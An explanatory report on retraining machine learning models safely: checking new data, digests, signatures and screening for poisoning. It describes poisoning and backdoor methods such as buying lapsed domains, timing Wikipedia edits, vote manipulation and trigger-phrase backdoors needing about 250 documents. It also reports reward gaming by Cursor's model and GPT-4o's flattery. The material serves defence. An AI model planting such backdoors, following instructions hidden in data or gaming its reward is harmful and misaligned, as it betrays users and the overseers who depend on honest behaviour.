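# Retraining machine learning models safely: checking new training data and signing each model version

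## What retraining is and what can go wrong at each cycle

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program handles a collection of examples well. Retraining means running that procedure again, with newer examples, for a model that people already use. A retraining cycle runs from the arrival of new data, called the batch, to the replacement of the old version. Each cycle puts different weights into service, so the operator must confirm again that the model is the right one and that it works.

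A hypothetical company answers customers' questions with a support chatbot built on an open-weight language model, one whose weights anyone can download. Every month, the company's engineers train the chatbot further on 200,000 new conversations, test the result and replace the previous version with it. Real companies do something similar. Intercom, a customer-service software firm, reported in *Announcing Fin Apex* that its support agent, which resolves almost two million customer issues a week, now runs on a model the firm trained on its own service data. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Intercom started with an open-weight model, but the company would not name it.

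### Why models go out of date

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the data it receives or the correct answers can change over time. Practitioners call this ordinary change "drift". If the company shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, for example, customers keep asking the same question but the assistant's old answer becomes wrong. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies, calls the resulting decline "a natural and expected occurrence" and lists retraining on recent data among the remedies.

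The accuracy a model loses without retraining varies widely. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared never retraining with three policies: retraining on a schedule, retraining when the error rate passes a threshold, and retraining when a statistical test detects a change. The study used 3,933 runs on one synthetic data stream and two built from real records. Among models that stayed frozen between retrainings, the one that never retrained classified 28.7% of network-traffic records correctly after the drift, compared with 84.4% for the one retrained on a schedule. For loan records, the figures were 48.9% and 70.4%. The schedule also beat the other two policies when drift was abrupt or gradual, because the error threshold tended to use up a limited number of retrainings on random noise before the drift began, and the statistical test mostly missed slow change. Dasari used small linear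 classifiers and supplied the right answer immediately after each prediction, so these results can't be used to estimate how quickly a language model becomes outdated.

Retraining also costs something. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision as a trade-off over T periods. With their notation slightly simplified, the total cost of a schedule is

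c·r + e·N·(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)

where r is the number of retrainings, c the cost of each, N the number of predictions per period, e the cost of one wrong prediction, and p the error rate in each period of whichever version is then in service. Suppose the support assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month, a wrong answer costs the company $2 and a retraining costs $20,000. The retraining then pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by five percentage points for one month, or by one point for five months. Regol and colleagues point out that the cost of retraining includes staff time for cleaning data and deploying the model as well as computing, and that deploying a new model generally carries more risk than keeping the old one. That risk is much harder to price than the computing.

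### The main forms of retraining

The forms differ in where training starts and in what the model learns from, and they overlap.

In scheduled retraining from a fixed base, engineers start from the same model each time and train it on the data they have collected, usually old and new batches together. After a year, they would retrain the support assistant by starting from the original download and training it on as many as 2.4 million conversations. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, worked roughly this way. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that each update involved new post-training. The company takes a general-purpose base model, trains it on a broad set of model answers, and then uses reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

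A warm start continues from the previous version's weights. The engineers train only on the 200,000 new conversations, which takes less compute, but the new version keeps whatever the old one learned, including any contamination. Dasari tested an extreme form of this, making a tiny update after every example. With these updates, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never fully retraining, at least for linear models when the correct answers were available immediately.

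The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines fine-tuning as adapting a pre-trained model to a particular task or domain by training it further on data for that task. The support assistant's monthly cycle counts as fine-tuning whether it starts from a fixed base or from last month's weights. Some teams leave the base weights unchanged and store the change in a small add-on file called an adapter. The model in service then consists of two files, and a fault in either one is a fault in the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) considers fine-tuned and continuously learning models to be at higher risk of degraded performance, and therefore recommends periodic testing.

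The fastest cycles learn from user feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model as often as every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights, runs its test suites and deploys the new version if they show no significant regression. In one comparison with live users, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

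Training on feedback can introduce faults even without an attacker. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The updated model, which reached all users by 25 April, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Before release, its standard test results had generally looked good and trial users had liked the model. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but none of the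 tests measured flattery.

### One cycle, step by step

Each retraining cycle uses and produces stored files, or artifacts. These include datasets, algorithms, models, configurations and the underlying software frameworks, according to *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating such files.

The company first assembles a batch of training data by exporting a month of conversations from its chat logs, removing personal details and discarding unusable conversations. Customers wrote part of every conversation, so anyone who can pose as a customer can put text into the training data. Data poisoning means deliberately altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a competitor's staff might spend a month steering conversations so that the assistant learns to call one product unsafe. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when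 the input contains a certain trigger. An assistant with a backdoor might approve any refund for a customer who types one odd phrase and treat everybody else normally.

The engineers then choose the training code and the configuration, a file of settings such as which batch to read and how many passes to make over it. If the configuration points to last month's batch by mistake, the job still finishes normally, but the model is a month out of date. The engineers also need a base model, which is either the original download or the version now in service.

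Training turns these inputs into new weights. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares this process with building ordinary software: the training data resembles the outside components that a program depends on, the training code resembles source code, training is the build, and the finished weights are the product. The comparison is useful because software engineers already have ways to protect each of these points. It fails in one respect, because nobody can read billions of weights to see what a model will do, as a programmer can with source code. The company therefore has to test the new version's behaviour and keep the results as another artifact.

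Engineers can track these files using digests, provenance records and a model registry. A digest is a short, fixed-length value that a cryptographic hash function calculates from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Correcting one typing error in one of the 200,000 conversations means the batch no longer matches its recorded digest. Provenance is the record of where an artifact came from and what people did to it, for example that the June batch came from the chat logs on 1 July and that a named engineer removed 3,000 duplicates. A model registry is a catalogue of model versions with their records and approval status, where an engineer can look up whether June's version passed its tests and who approved it.

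When someone approves the new weights, that person or an automated service can use a private key to add a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The support assistant's server could refuse to load weights without a signature from the release team. A signature is valid only for the exact file that was signed, so *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats signing again as part of every fine-tuning, even one that changes only a few weights.

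### Three separate questions

Anyone judging a new model version needs to answer three questions that are easily confused: whether the file is the one the company approved (integrity), who vouches for it (authenticity), and whether it is accurate and safe enough for its job. Cryptography cannot answer the third question.

NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists exactly two assurances that a valid signature provides: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody has modified it since. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, likewise defines model signing as producing a verifiable record of a model's origin and integrity. Because a signature shows only that the file has not changed since signing, it identifies the approved file only if the release team always signs after approval. Similarly, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that digests verify data only against its source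 and cannot detect changes made before publication.

The 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, showed that a file with a valid signature can still be dangerous. Attackers inserted malicious code into software libraries that SolarWinds then signed and released to its customers. According to the security company HiddenLayer, the libraries went undetected for months, partly because they carried a valid digital certificate. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that SolarWinds had signed the file and that it was the one SolarWinds had released. OpenAI's April 2025 model would also have passed such a check, since it was the version the company had meant to release.

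### Where faults enter, and which check addresses each

Several of these faults have already occurred outside the laboratory. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had fired an intern for interfering with a training process. They also cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Anyone with one of these tokens might have been able to upload a malicious model under the token owner's name.

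| Step | Fault | In the support assistant | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting the batch | Bad source | Fake customers write some of the conversations | Provenance of the data, and screening of its content |
| Storing the batch | Altered data | Someone edits answers about refunds after the review | Comparison with the digest taken on receipt |
| Training | Wrong code | The job runs an outdated or tampered script | Signed record of the code, settings and data the job used |
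| Storing the weights | Swapped weights | Another file replaces the one the company tested | Signature and digest, verified before loading |
| Release | Unapproved release | An engineer deploys a version that failed its tests | Approval status in the registry, and limits on who can release |
| Serving | Old version put back | March's model returns in June | Comparison with the version the registry lists as current |

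The first fault is the hardest to catch because fake customers produce genuine log files. Every digest matches and what the provenance record states is accurate, so only examining the data's content or the trained model's behaviour can expose the fake customers. A signature check can also miss the last two faults. March's model still has the valid signature it received in March, and an engineer with access to the signing process can obtain a valid signature for a version that nobody approved. PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, tells its users that signed statements about a release do not replace basic precautions such as limiting who can start the publishing process.

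All of this recurs at every cycle. In May 2025, six agencies published joint advice on securing AI data: the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. They said that new data and user feedback must be verified and validated each time they enter a model, and must meet the same security standards as the original training data. The support assistant's engineers have a month to do this. At Cursor's pace, engineers have about five hours to collect the data and to train, test and release the model. Cursor learned through monitoring that its model tended to put off edits.

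## Checking the source, integrity and quality of new data

In June, the support assistant's engineers export a month of conversations from the chat logs as usual. This time they also want to use a public collection of customer-service dialogues and several thousand Wikipedia articles about products the company sells. The company runs the chat system itself, but strangers compiled the dialogues and anyone can edit the articles, so a check that works for one source may be useless for another. Intake is the procedure each source goes through after it arrives and before a training job may read it.

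Two sets of government guidance cover most of this work. The first, issued in May 2025 by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, concentrates on verifying, signing and storing data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published the second, on AI supply chains, in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from seven other countries. Its summary of the revision, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists quarantining and testing data among the main additions.

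### From arrival to acceptance

The engineers first establish who supplied the data and whether the company may train on it. For the chat logs, they read the privacy notice that customers accepted, and for the public dialogues they read the licence, which may cover less than it appears to. *HarmTrace* (2026), a paper on harmful internet memes, describes a plan to release its labels for 10,662 memes but to distribute the images only as the licences of the original collections allow.

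The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) recommends vetting data suppliers much as banks vet new customers, by checking who owns them, who could put pressure on them, and how they protect their systems. It also warns that encryption and access controls are the wrong tools against poisoned training data, because they keep outsiders away from a file that may already be poisoned when it arrives.

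An unfamiliar public dataset may have no supplier to question. For AI agents that pick datasets for research, *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) proposes looking for a credible publication that used the dataset, checking the dataset's downloads and citations, and comparing its size, distributions and schema (its list of fields and their types) with those of related datasets. People can do the same checks. Download counts are probably the weakest evidence, since a short script can inflate them.

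The next step is to quarantine the data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping outside data on dedicated, isolated systems and moving it to internal storage only after it passes a basic security check. Some file formats can run code when opened, and an isolated machine limits the damage. Text can also be harmful. If the engineers use a language model to clean the dialogues, a dialogue might contain an instruction to rate it as excellent, and the model might follow that instruction.

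In quarantine, the engineers calculate a digest of each downloaded file and compare it with the one the publisher released. They should get the published digest by a separate route if they can, because an attacker who replaced the file on a website could also replace the digest next to it. The NSA and its partners advise discarding the data if the two digests differ. Sometimes the publisher's digests are faulty. In September 2025, a user reported on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), the public site where Wikipedia's operator tracks software faults, that one checksum file for the English Wikipedia download was 476 bytes long, compared with 124 kilobytes in August. Anyone downloading that month's copy had nothing reliable to compare it with. The sensible response is to use the August copy or wait, rather than skip the check.

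A matching digest doesn't prove that the file was clean when its publisher calculated the digest. If someone had already added 500 fake dialogues to the public collection, the file would still match.

Engineers also examine the content of new data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends automated scans for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks. At this stage, engineers run detectors for deliberate poisoning, malware scanners, and searches for card numbers or passwords. They then run quality tests to find missing fields, duplicates and other routine faults, which cause most of the problems in an ordinary month.

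The engineers then sign the accepted snapshot. The NSA and its partners recommend digitally signing data at intake and having the person who makes each revision sign it. For example, in June, the engineer who exported the logs signs the export, and a colleague who removes 3,000 duplicates signs the second version. If somebody notices in August that half the refund conversations are missing, the team can use the signatures to identify whose revision to check. If the whole team shared one key, they could tell only that someone on the team had made the change. The agencies also recommend signature standards that should withstand quantum computers.

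The agencies recommend storing data in an append-only, signed database, where people can add entries but can't alter old ones unnoticed. Any lasting change, even cropping an image, should produce a new entry with a note of what changed. They allow deleting old material that is no longer relevant.

In the last check, the training job verifies the database's certificate when training starts. If verification fails, the agencies advise aborting the run and auditing the whole database for modifications. For the support assistant, aborting the run means that May's version stays in service for a few more days, which does little harm. Someone should write the rule down beforehand, because a failed certificate is easy to dismiss as an administrative problem the evening before a release.

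### Links that change and snapshots taken at a known time

Publishers distribute many large image datasets as lists of web links with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. The publisher may have checked the images when compiling the list, but a user who downloads them two years later gets whatever the sites now serve. An attacker can exploit this by buying a lapsed domain name and putting new images at the old addresses, which researchers call split-view poisoning.

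*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) estimates the cost of poisoning image datasets by buying lapsed domains that once hosted their images. In each of ten datasets, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for $60 a year or less, and earlier attacks had succeeded with 0.01%. For $1,000, an attacker could control between 0.02% and 0.79%. The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already done this and found none.

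The researchers proposed that publishers add a digest of each image to the list, so that downloaders can discard any image that has changed. The maintainers of six datasets did so after the researchers contacted them, but three datasets released after the study first appeared did not include digests. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, but a strict check discards them all. Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image changes slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft an image to fool a perceptual hash.

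Publishing digests also helps only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets had included digests for years, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per dataset could verify them.

Three of those six datasets together make up LAION-5B. LAION, the German non-profit that publishes it, had calculated digests for its images after the 2023 study. That December, a Stanford researcher reported that 1,008 of the dataset's 5.8 billion links led to known or likely child sexual abuse images. Those images could still have matched their digests, since they were in the dataset from the start. LAION (2024) withdrew the dataset, compared its stored digests with lists of more than 16 million from child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links without anyone opening the images. Many of the links were probably dead by then. This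 method finds only images that someone has already identified, and LAION concluded that its earlier automatic filters had not been reliable enough on their own.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because people train models on periodic copies of it, known as dumps, which keep any vandalism that volunteers haven't reverted by the time a page is copied. At the time of the study, copying began on the 1st and 20th of each month and followed a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about 30 minutes when most articles would be copied. About a third of reversions took longer than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below that. They proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each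 dump back while editors review it. They estimated that editors revert half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

The researchers told Wikimedia, which acknowledged the problem. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2* (2026) records a January 2026 decision to move to a new export process and publish dumps once a month. An attacker therefore has fewer dumps to target, but a well-timed edit works just as well if the dump's timing is predictable. The support assistant's engineers can create the delay themselves by downloading the June dump, waiting a week, and dropping any article text that volunteers have reverted in the meantime.

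They could also pay for Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, which supplies each article with an estimate of how likely editors are to revert the latest change, the article's protection level and the editor's record. One sample entry, for the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics, gives a 72% chance that editors will revert a change by someone with 1,632 previous edits, which should prompt a second look. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* warns that the signals are neither filters nor judgements about truth.

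### Pages collected by crawlers

Data from a general web crawl has no original version to compare with and no editor who reverts bad changes. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text an attacker posts in public comment sections would end up in a training set. They multiplied the probabilities that a page has comments, that the comment survives conversion to plain text, and that the page then passes the filters.

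0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry the attacker's text into training. In earlier research, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At this rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get that many through, which an automated commenting program could do. The estimate overstates the attacker's access because it treats every page with a detected comment system as open, and many sites require an account. The researchers simulated the comments and posted none on real sites.

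Deliberately bad pages have already entered public training datasets. Some website owners who object to AI training serve crawlers endless nonsense or plausible text containing errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 564 distinct documents of this kind in six months of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and one more in FineWeb, a filtered dataset built from it.

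Their test of the filters is more worrying than the count. They collected code from a service that deliberately generates faulty examples, and human reviewers found defects in 66.5% of a sample. The filters from a well-known code dataset kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. FineWeb's filters kept only 13.0% of the service's prose, but they also kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, because they rejected the format that both shared. Filters like these remove a lot of poor-quality data, but they check form, so false statements in good English can pass.

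The NSA and its partners suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many independent sites, and advise organisations without the resources to vet crawled data not to use it for now. The support assistant has little need for crawled data, but the company's base model almost certainly learned from it. The agencies therefore recommend asking the base model's developer for assurances about the model's training data.

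### Data that nobody vouches for

The chat logs have no publisher, so the company has to create the first digest itself. It should do so at the moment of export, because a digest can reveal only later changes. Counting the conversations can help detect earlier losses. If the chat system handled 204,000 conversations in June and the export contains 200,000, someone should be able to explain the missing 4,000. They may have been empty, or the export may have failed for an hour on the busiest day of the month. Data the engineers deliberately drop matters as much as the data they keep, as Cursor found with the invalid commands it discarded.

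User ratings are easier to manipulate than logs. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single user who can only write prompts and vote on answers can change a model's behaviour for everyone. The attacker writes prompts that make the model produce a planted statement only some of the time, then upvotes the answers that contain it and downvotes the rest. After training on those votes, the model had learned invented facts and false financial news, and wrote less secure code.

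Limiting the number of ratings counted per account makes it harder for an attacker to skew the data. Suppose the assistant receives 20,000 ratings a month, and one account casts 1,000 of them, or 5%. If the company counts no more than five ratings per account, the attacker needs 200 accounts to have the same influence. Counting ratings only from customers who have completed an order makes the attack harder still. A determined attacker can still meet both requirements, so the engineers should also look for groups of accounts that praise the same unusual claim.

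Even honest user ratings can teach a model bad habits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about chatbots in commercial use, reports that users seldom reward a clarifying question but do reward the final answer, so a model trained on their ratings learns to stop asking questions and to write at length. Users also often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people are exchanging thanks and compliments, which teaches the model to flatter. After a failed experiment, the team stopped training directly on these ratings and used them only to help rank candidate answers. OpenAI had the same problem with flattery in April 2025, at a much larger scale.

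Another option is to keep each person's feedback out of the shared model. *UPSHIFT* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights frozen and uses a user's past corrections to estimate a direction in the model's internal activity. When that user asks something, the program adds a scaled copy of the direction to that activity while the model generates its answer. A malicious user then mostly spoils their own answers, but a useful correction from one user doesn't help the others.

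Contractors who label data rarely set out to do harm, but they get tired and they read instructions differently. The usual check is to give some items to two or more people independently and measure how far they agree. Raw agreement can mislead. If two labellers each mark 90% of answers as acceptable, they will agree 82% of the time even if both are choosing at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

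κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If the two labellers agree on 86% of answers, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. A figure of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 86% turns out to be poor.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, three researchers looking for defects in 322 documents reached 0.92 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human labels at only 0.16 to 0.57 on Cohen's kappa. A company that wants to replace its contractors with a model should run this comparison on its own data first. Agreement also depends on the question. In a blind audit of the *HarmTrace* labels, auditors matched the final answer 90% of the time on what kind of target a meme attacked, but scored about 0.80 when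 they had to name the target or mark it in the picture.

High agreement between contractors doesn't prove that their labels are right. Two contractors who both paste the questions into the same chatbot will agree almost perfectly. The company can catch some of the resulting errors by mixing in questions that its own staff have already answered, which also gives an accuracy figure for each contractor.

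Synthetic data, which is generated by a program, inherits that program's faults. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises preferring real data or giving it more weight, although it accepts synthetic data as a way to protect sensitive content. Rewriting a suspicious text with a language model does not reliably clean it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude attacks, such as strings of nonsense, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

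Each synthetic record therefore needs a note of the model and prompt that produced it and of any real record it came from. *MagBridge-Battery* (2026) presents a dataset of battery measurements that includes 600 synthetic faults, each linked to the clean measurement it derives from. Splitting the records without regard to these links put 292 faults in a different subset from their originals. A model could then be trained on one version of a measurement and tested on the other, which would inflate its score.

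### Routine quality tests

Most faults in a monthly batch are accidents, and simple rules find many of them. For the support assistant, the rules might look like this.

| Test | Rule for the June batch | A fault that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Every record has a conversation number, a date and at least one customer message | The date has the right format but belongs to another conversation |
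| Range | Dates fall in June, and delivery distances lie between 0 and 500 miles | A wrong distance of 60 miles |
| Missing values | No more than 1% of records lack a product code | Staff type "other" to get past the field |
| Duplicates | No two conversations have the same text once names, times and order numbers are gone | A paraphrase |
| Overlap with the test set | No conversation or customer appears in both | Two customers paste in the same complaint from a forum |

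Engineers can write such rules as code with open-source libraries like Great Expectations or Pandera and run them automatically on every batch. TensorFlow Data Validation drafts a schema from an earlier batch for an engineer to correct. For very large text collections, DataTrove has ready-made filters, and Zhang and colleagues used it to reproduce the pipelines they tested. Engineers should also decide beforehand which failures block a batch and which only produce a warning, because a rule that everyone overrides each month is worse than no rule.

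The NSA and its partners warn that repeated records can make a model fit those examples too closely and generalise worse. Checking for duplicates needs more care than the other tests because the obvious method, comparing file digests, finds only exact copies of a file. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined datasets that turn malicious programs into pictures for a classifier. In one with 1.3 million images, duplicates had been removed from the program files, so every file had a unique digest, yet 15.6% of the images duplicated another image. When the researchers split that dataset at random, 14.2% of the test images were pixel-for-pixel copies of training images.

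For conversations, the equivalent is to strip out names, times and order numbers and then calculate a digest of what remains. That still leaves near-duplicates. A common way to find them is to break each text into overlapping runs of three words and compare the two sets, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Where is my parcel today" and "Where is my parcel now" each contain three runs of three consecutive words, and they share two of them. Together they have four different runs, so their similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A set of 200,000 conversations contains about 20 billion pairs, too many to compare one by one, so engineers use MinHash, a technique that condenses each text into a short signature and compares only likely matches. A person should check the borderline cases. For *HarmTrace*, reviewers checked possible near-duplicates by hand and put each confirmed group in a single subset, but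 kept memes that reused a familiar picture with a different caption.

Overlap with the test set matters most to anyone judging the new version, because the model can score well on questions it has already seen. Repeated retraining tends to introduce this overlap. For example, if the engineers drew the test set from January's logs, a customer who reopens a January conversation in June brings it into the new batch. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of public brain-scan datasets, recommends checking for duplicates before reporting any score and publishing the results at several similarity thresholds. It also found that provenance records alone would often have revealed that one dataset contained another. Its own check detected the same scan in a new file format but not two different scans of the same patient. The support assistant has the same problem with customers who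 write in twice, so the rule in the table covers customers as well as conversations.

### A change from miles to kilometres

The NSA and its partners give the example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. In the support assistant's case, each record includes the distance from the customer to the nearest warehouse. Delivery is free within 20 miles, and a script uses the distance to write sample answers for training. On 16 June, the logistics team updates its software, and the distances start arriving in kilometres.

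A customer who lives 15 miles away now has a distance of 24, in kilometres. The script compares that number with the 20-mile limit and writes an answer telling the customer to pay for delivery. Everyone between about 12.4 and 20 miles from a warehouse gets the same wrong answer, and the new model learns from thousands of these examples.

The basic tests miss the fault. The field still contains a number, so the schema test passes, and no values are missing. The longest delivery, 180 miles, becomes 290 kilometres, which is still below the limit of 500. The digests match because nobody altered the file after the export, and the engineer's signature is valid. A comparison with earlier data does reveal the fault. The median distance was 11 in May, but the daily median is close to 18 from 16 June. A statistical drift test or a simple chart of daily medians would show the jump. The ratio of about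 1.6 strongly suggests a change from miles to kilometres.

The engineers confirm it by recalculating the distance for 100 records from the customers' postcodes. One of them then converts the affected records, saves them as new entries with a note of the reason, and signs the revision. This takes longer than overwriting the originals, but makes it less likely that a colleague who finds the problem later will convert the same records again. The engineers also add a field for the unit to the schema. This field will reveal another change of unit only if the logistics software labels its units correctly, so they keep the postcode check too.

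### Finding one changed record

After these steps the June batch exists in at least three versions: the raw export, the one without duplicates and the one with corrected distances. Dataset version control gives each version a permanent identifier and records how it differs from the last. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, does this with digests of files and folders. DVC, an open-source tool that works with Git, keeps large datasets in separate storage and puts a small file with their digests into Git.

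A single digest for the whole batch shows that something has changed but not what. A list with one digest per conversation would show it, at the cost of comparing 200,000 entries. A tree of digests, often called a Merkle tree, is a neater arrangement. The program calculates a digest for each record, joins the digests in pairs, and calculates a digest of each pair:

parent = H(left ‖ right)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means placing one value after the other. The program repeats this with the new digests until only one remains, the root. With 200,000 records this takes 18 levels, since 2¹⁸ is 262,144.

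Suppose someone changes "14 days" to "30 days" in one conversation. That record's digest changes, and so does every digest above it up to the root. To find the record, an engineer compares the stored tree with a fresh one, starting at the roots, which differ. If the left branches below them match, the change must be on the right, and the engineer ignores the left half. Each level halves the search, so 18 comparisons lead to the altered conversation. The program still has to read every record once to build the fresh tree, so only the comparison is faster, which matters most when the two copies are in different places.

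If the tree arranges records by position, adding or removing a conversation at the beginning shifts every later record by one and changes almost every digest. Arranging the tree by conversation number avoids this problem.

The engineers need to sign only the root. If an attacker edits a conversation and rebuilds the tree, the root will change and the old signature won't cover it. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes plans to extend OpenSSF's model-signing method to datasets, with the digests for data, model and related files in one manifest. Combined with other records, the manifest would let a company look up which of its models were trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned.

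A tree also helps when a customer asks the company to erase a conversation. The engineers can delete the text and keep its digest, so the signed root remains valid for everything else. They should add a random value to each record before calculating its digest, and delete that value if they delete the text. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, calculate its digest and see whether it matches the one the company kept.

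## Screening new data for deliberate poisoning

The June batch has passed quarantine and the quality tests, but so have any conversations that a competitor's staff wrote while posing as customers. Finding them is a separate task, and its difficulty depends mostly on how many fakes an attacker needs.

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data that an attacker controls. That made large models look safer, since even 0.1% of their training data is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights), and the standard training set contained about 20 tokens per parameter. For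 the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and double that amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and trained every combination three times.

The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

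Fine-tuning, which is closer to what the support assistant's engineers do, gave the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, so that it would answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German. At all three dataset sizes they tried, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a curve to these runs:

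success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to this curve, if the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. The training settings mattered more than the size of the dataset. Raising the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) by a factor of 16 reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

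Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, though only slowly in a model that was still in pretraining. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. With a warm start, clean conversations from July and August may therefore gradually remove a backdoor from June. But engineers who start from the fixed base each month and reuse the old batches will train on June's poison every time.

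The behaviours in these experiments were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full post-training that commercial models go through. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) covered some of this in *SilentCall*. They trained agents, which are models that can run commands, to slip a malicious command in among their normal ones. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where these made up almost half the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The amount of clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 models with a working backdoor also ran the malicious command on more than 2% of ordinary requests, so someone would probably have noticed.

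Evidence on whether later training removes a backdoor is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 produced a backdoor with a success rate above 90%, but that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, and their backdoor survived a longer clean training process that included the same kind of preference training. Their largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that a user might type anyway, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. When they cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, although that figure comes from a single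 training run.

An attacker therefore needs anywhere from a few dozen records for a simple behaviour to about a thousand for a complicated one. For the support assistant, 250 records is a reasonable planning figure.

### What sampling and filtering would find

Suppose 250 of June's 200,000 conversations are fake, or one in 800. If the engineers read 1,000 conversations chosen at random, the probability that they see at least one fake is

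1 − (1 − 250/200,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.71

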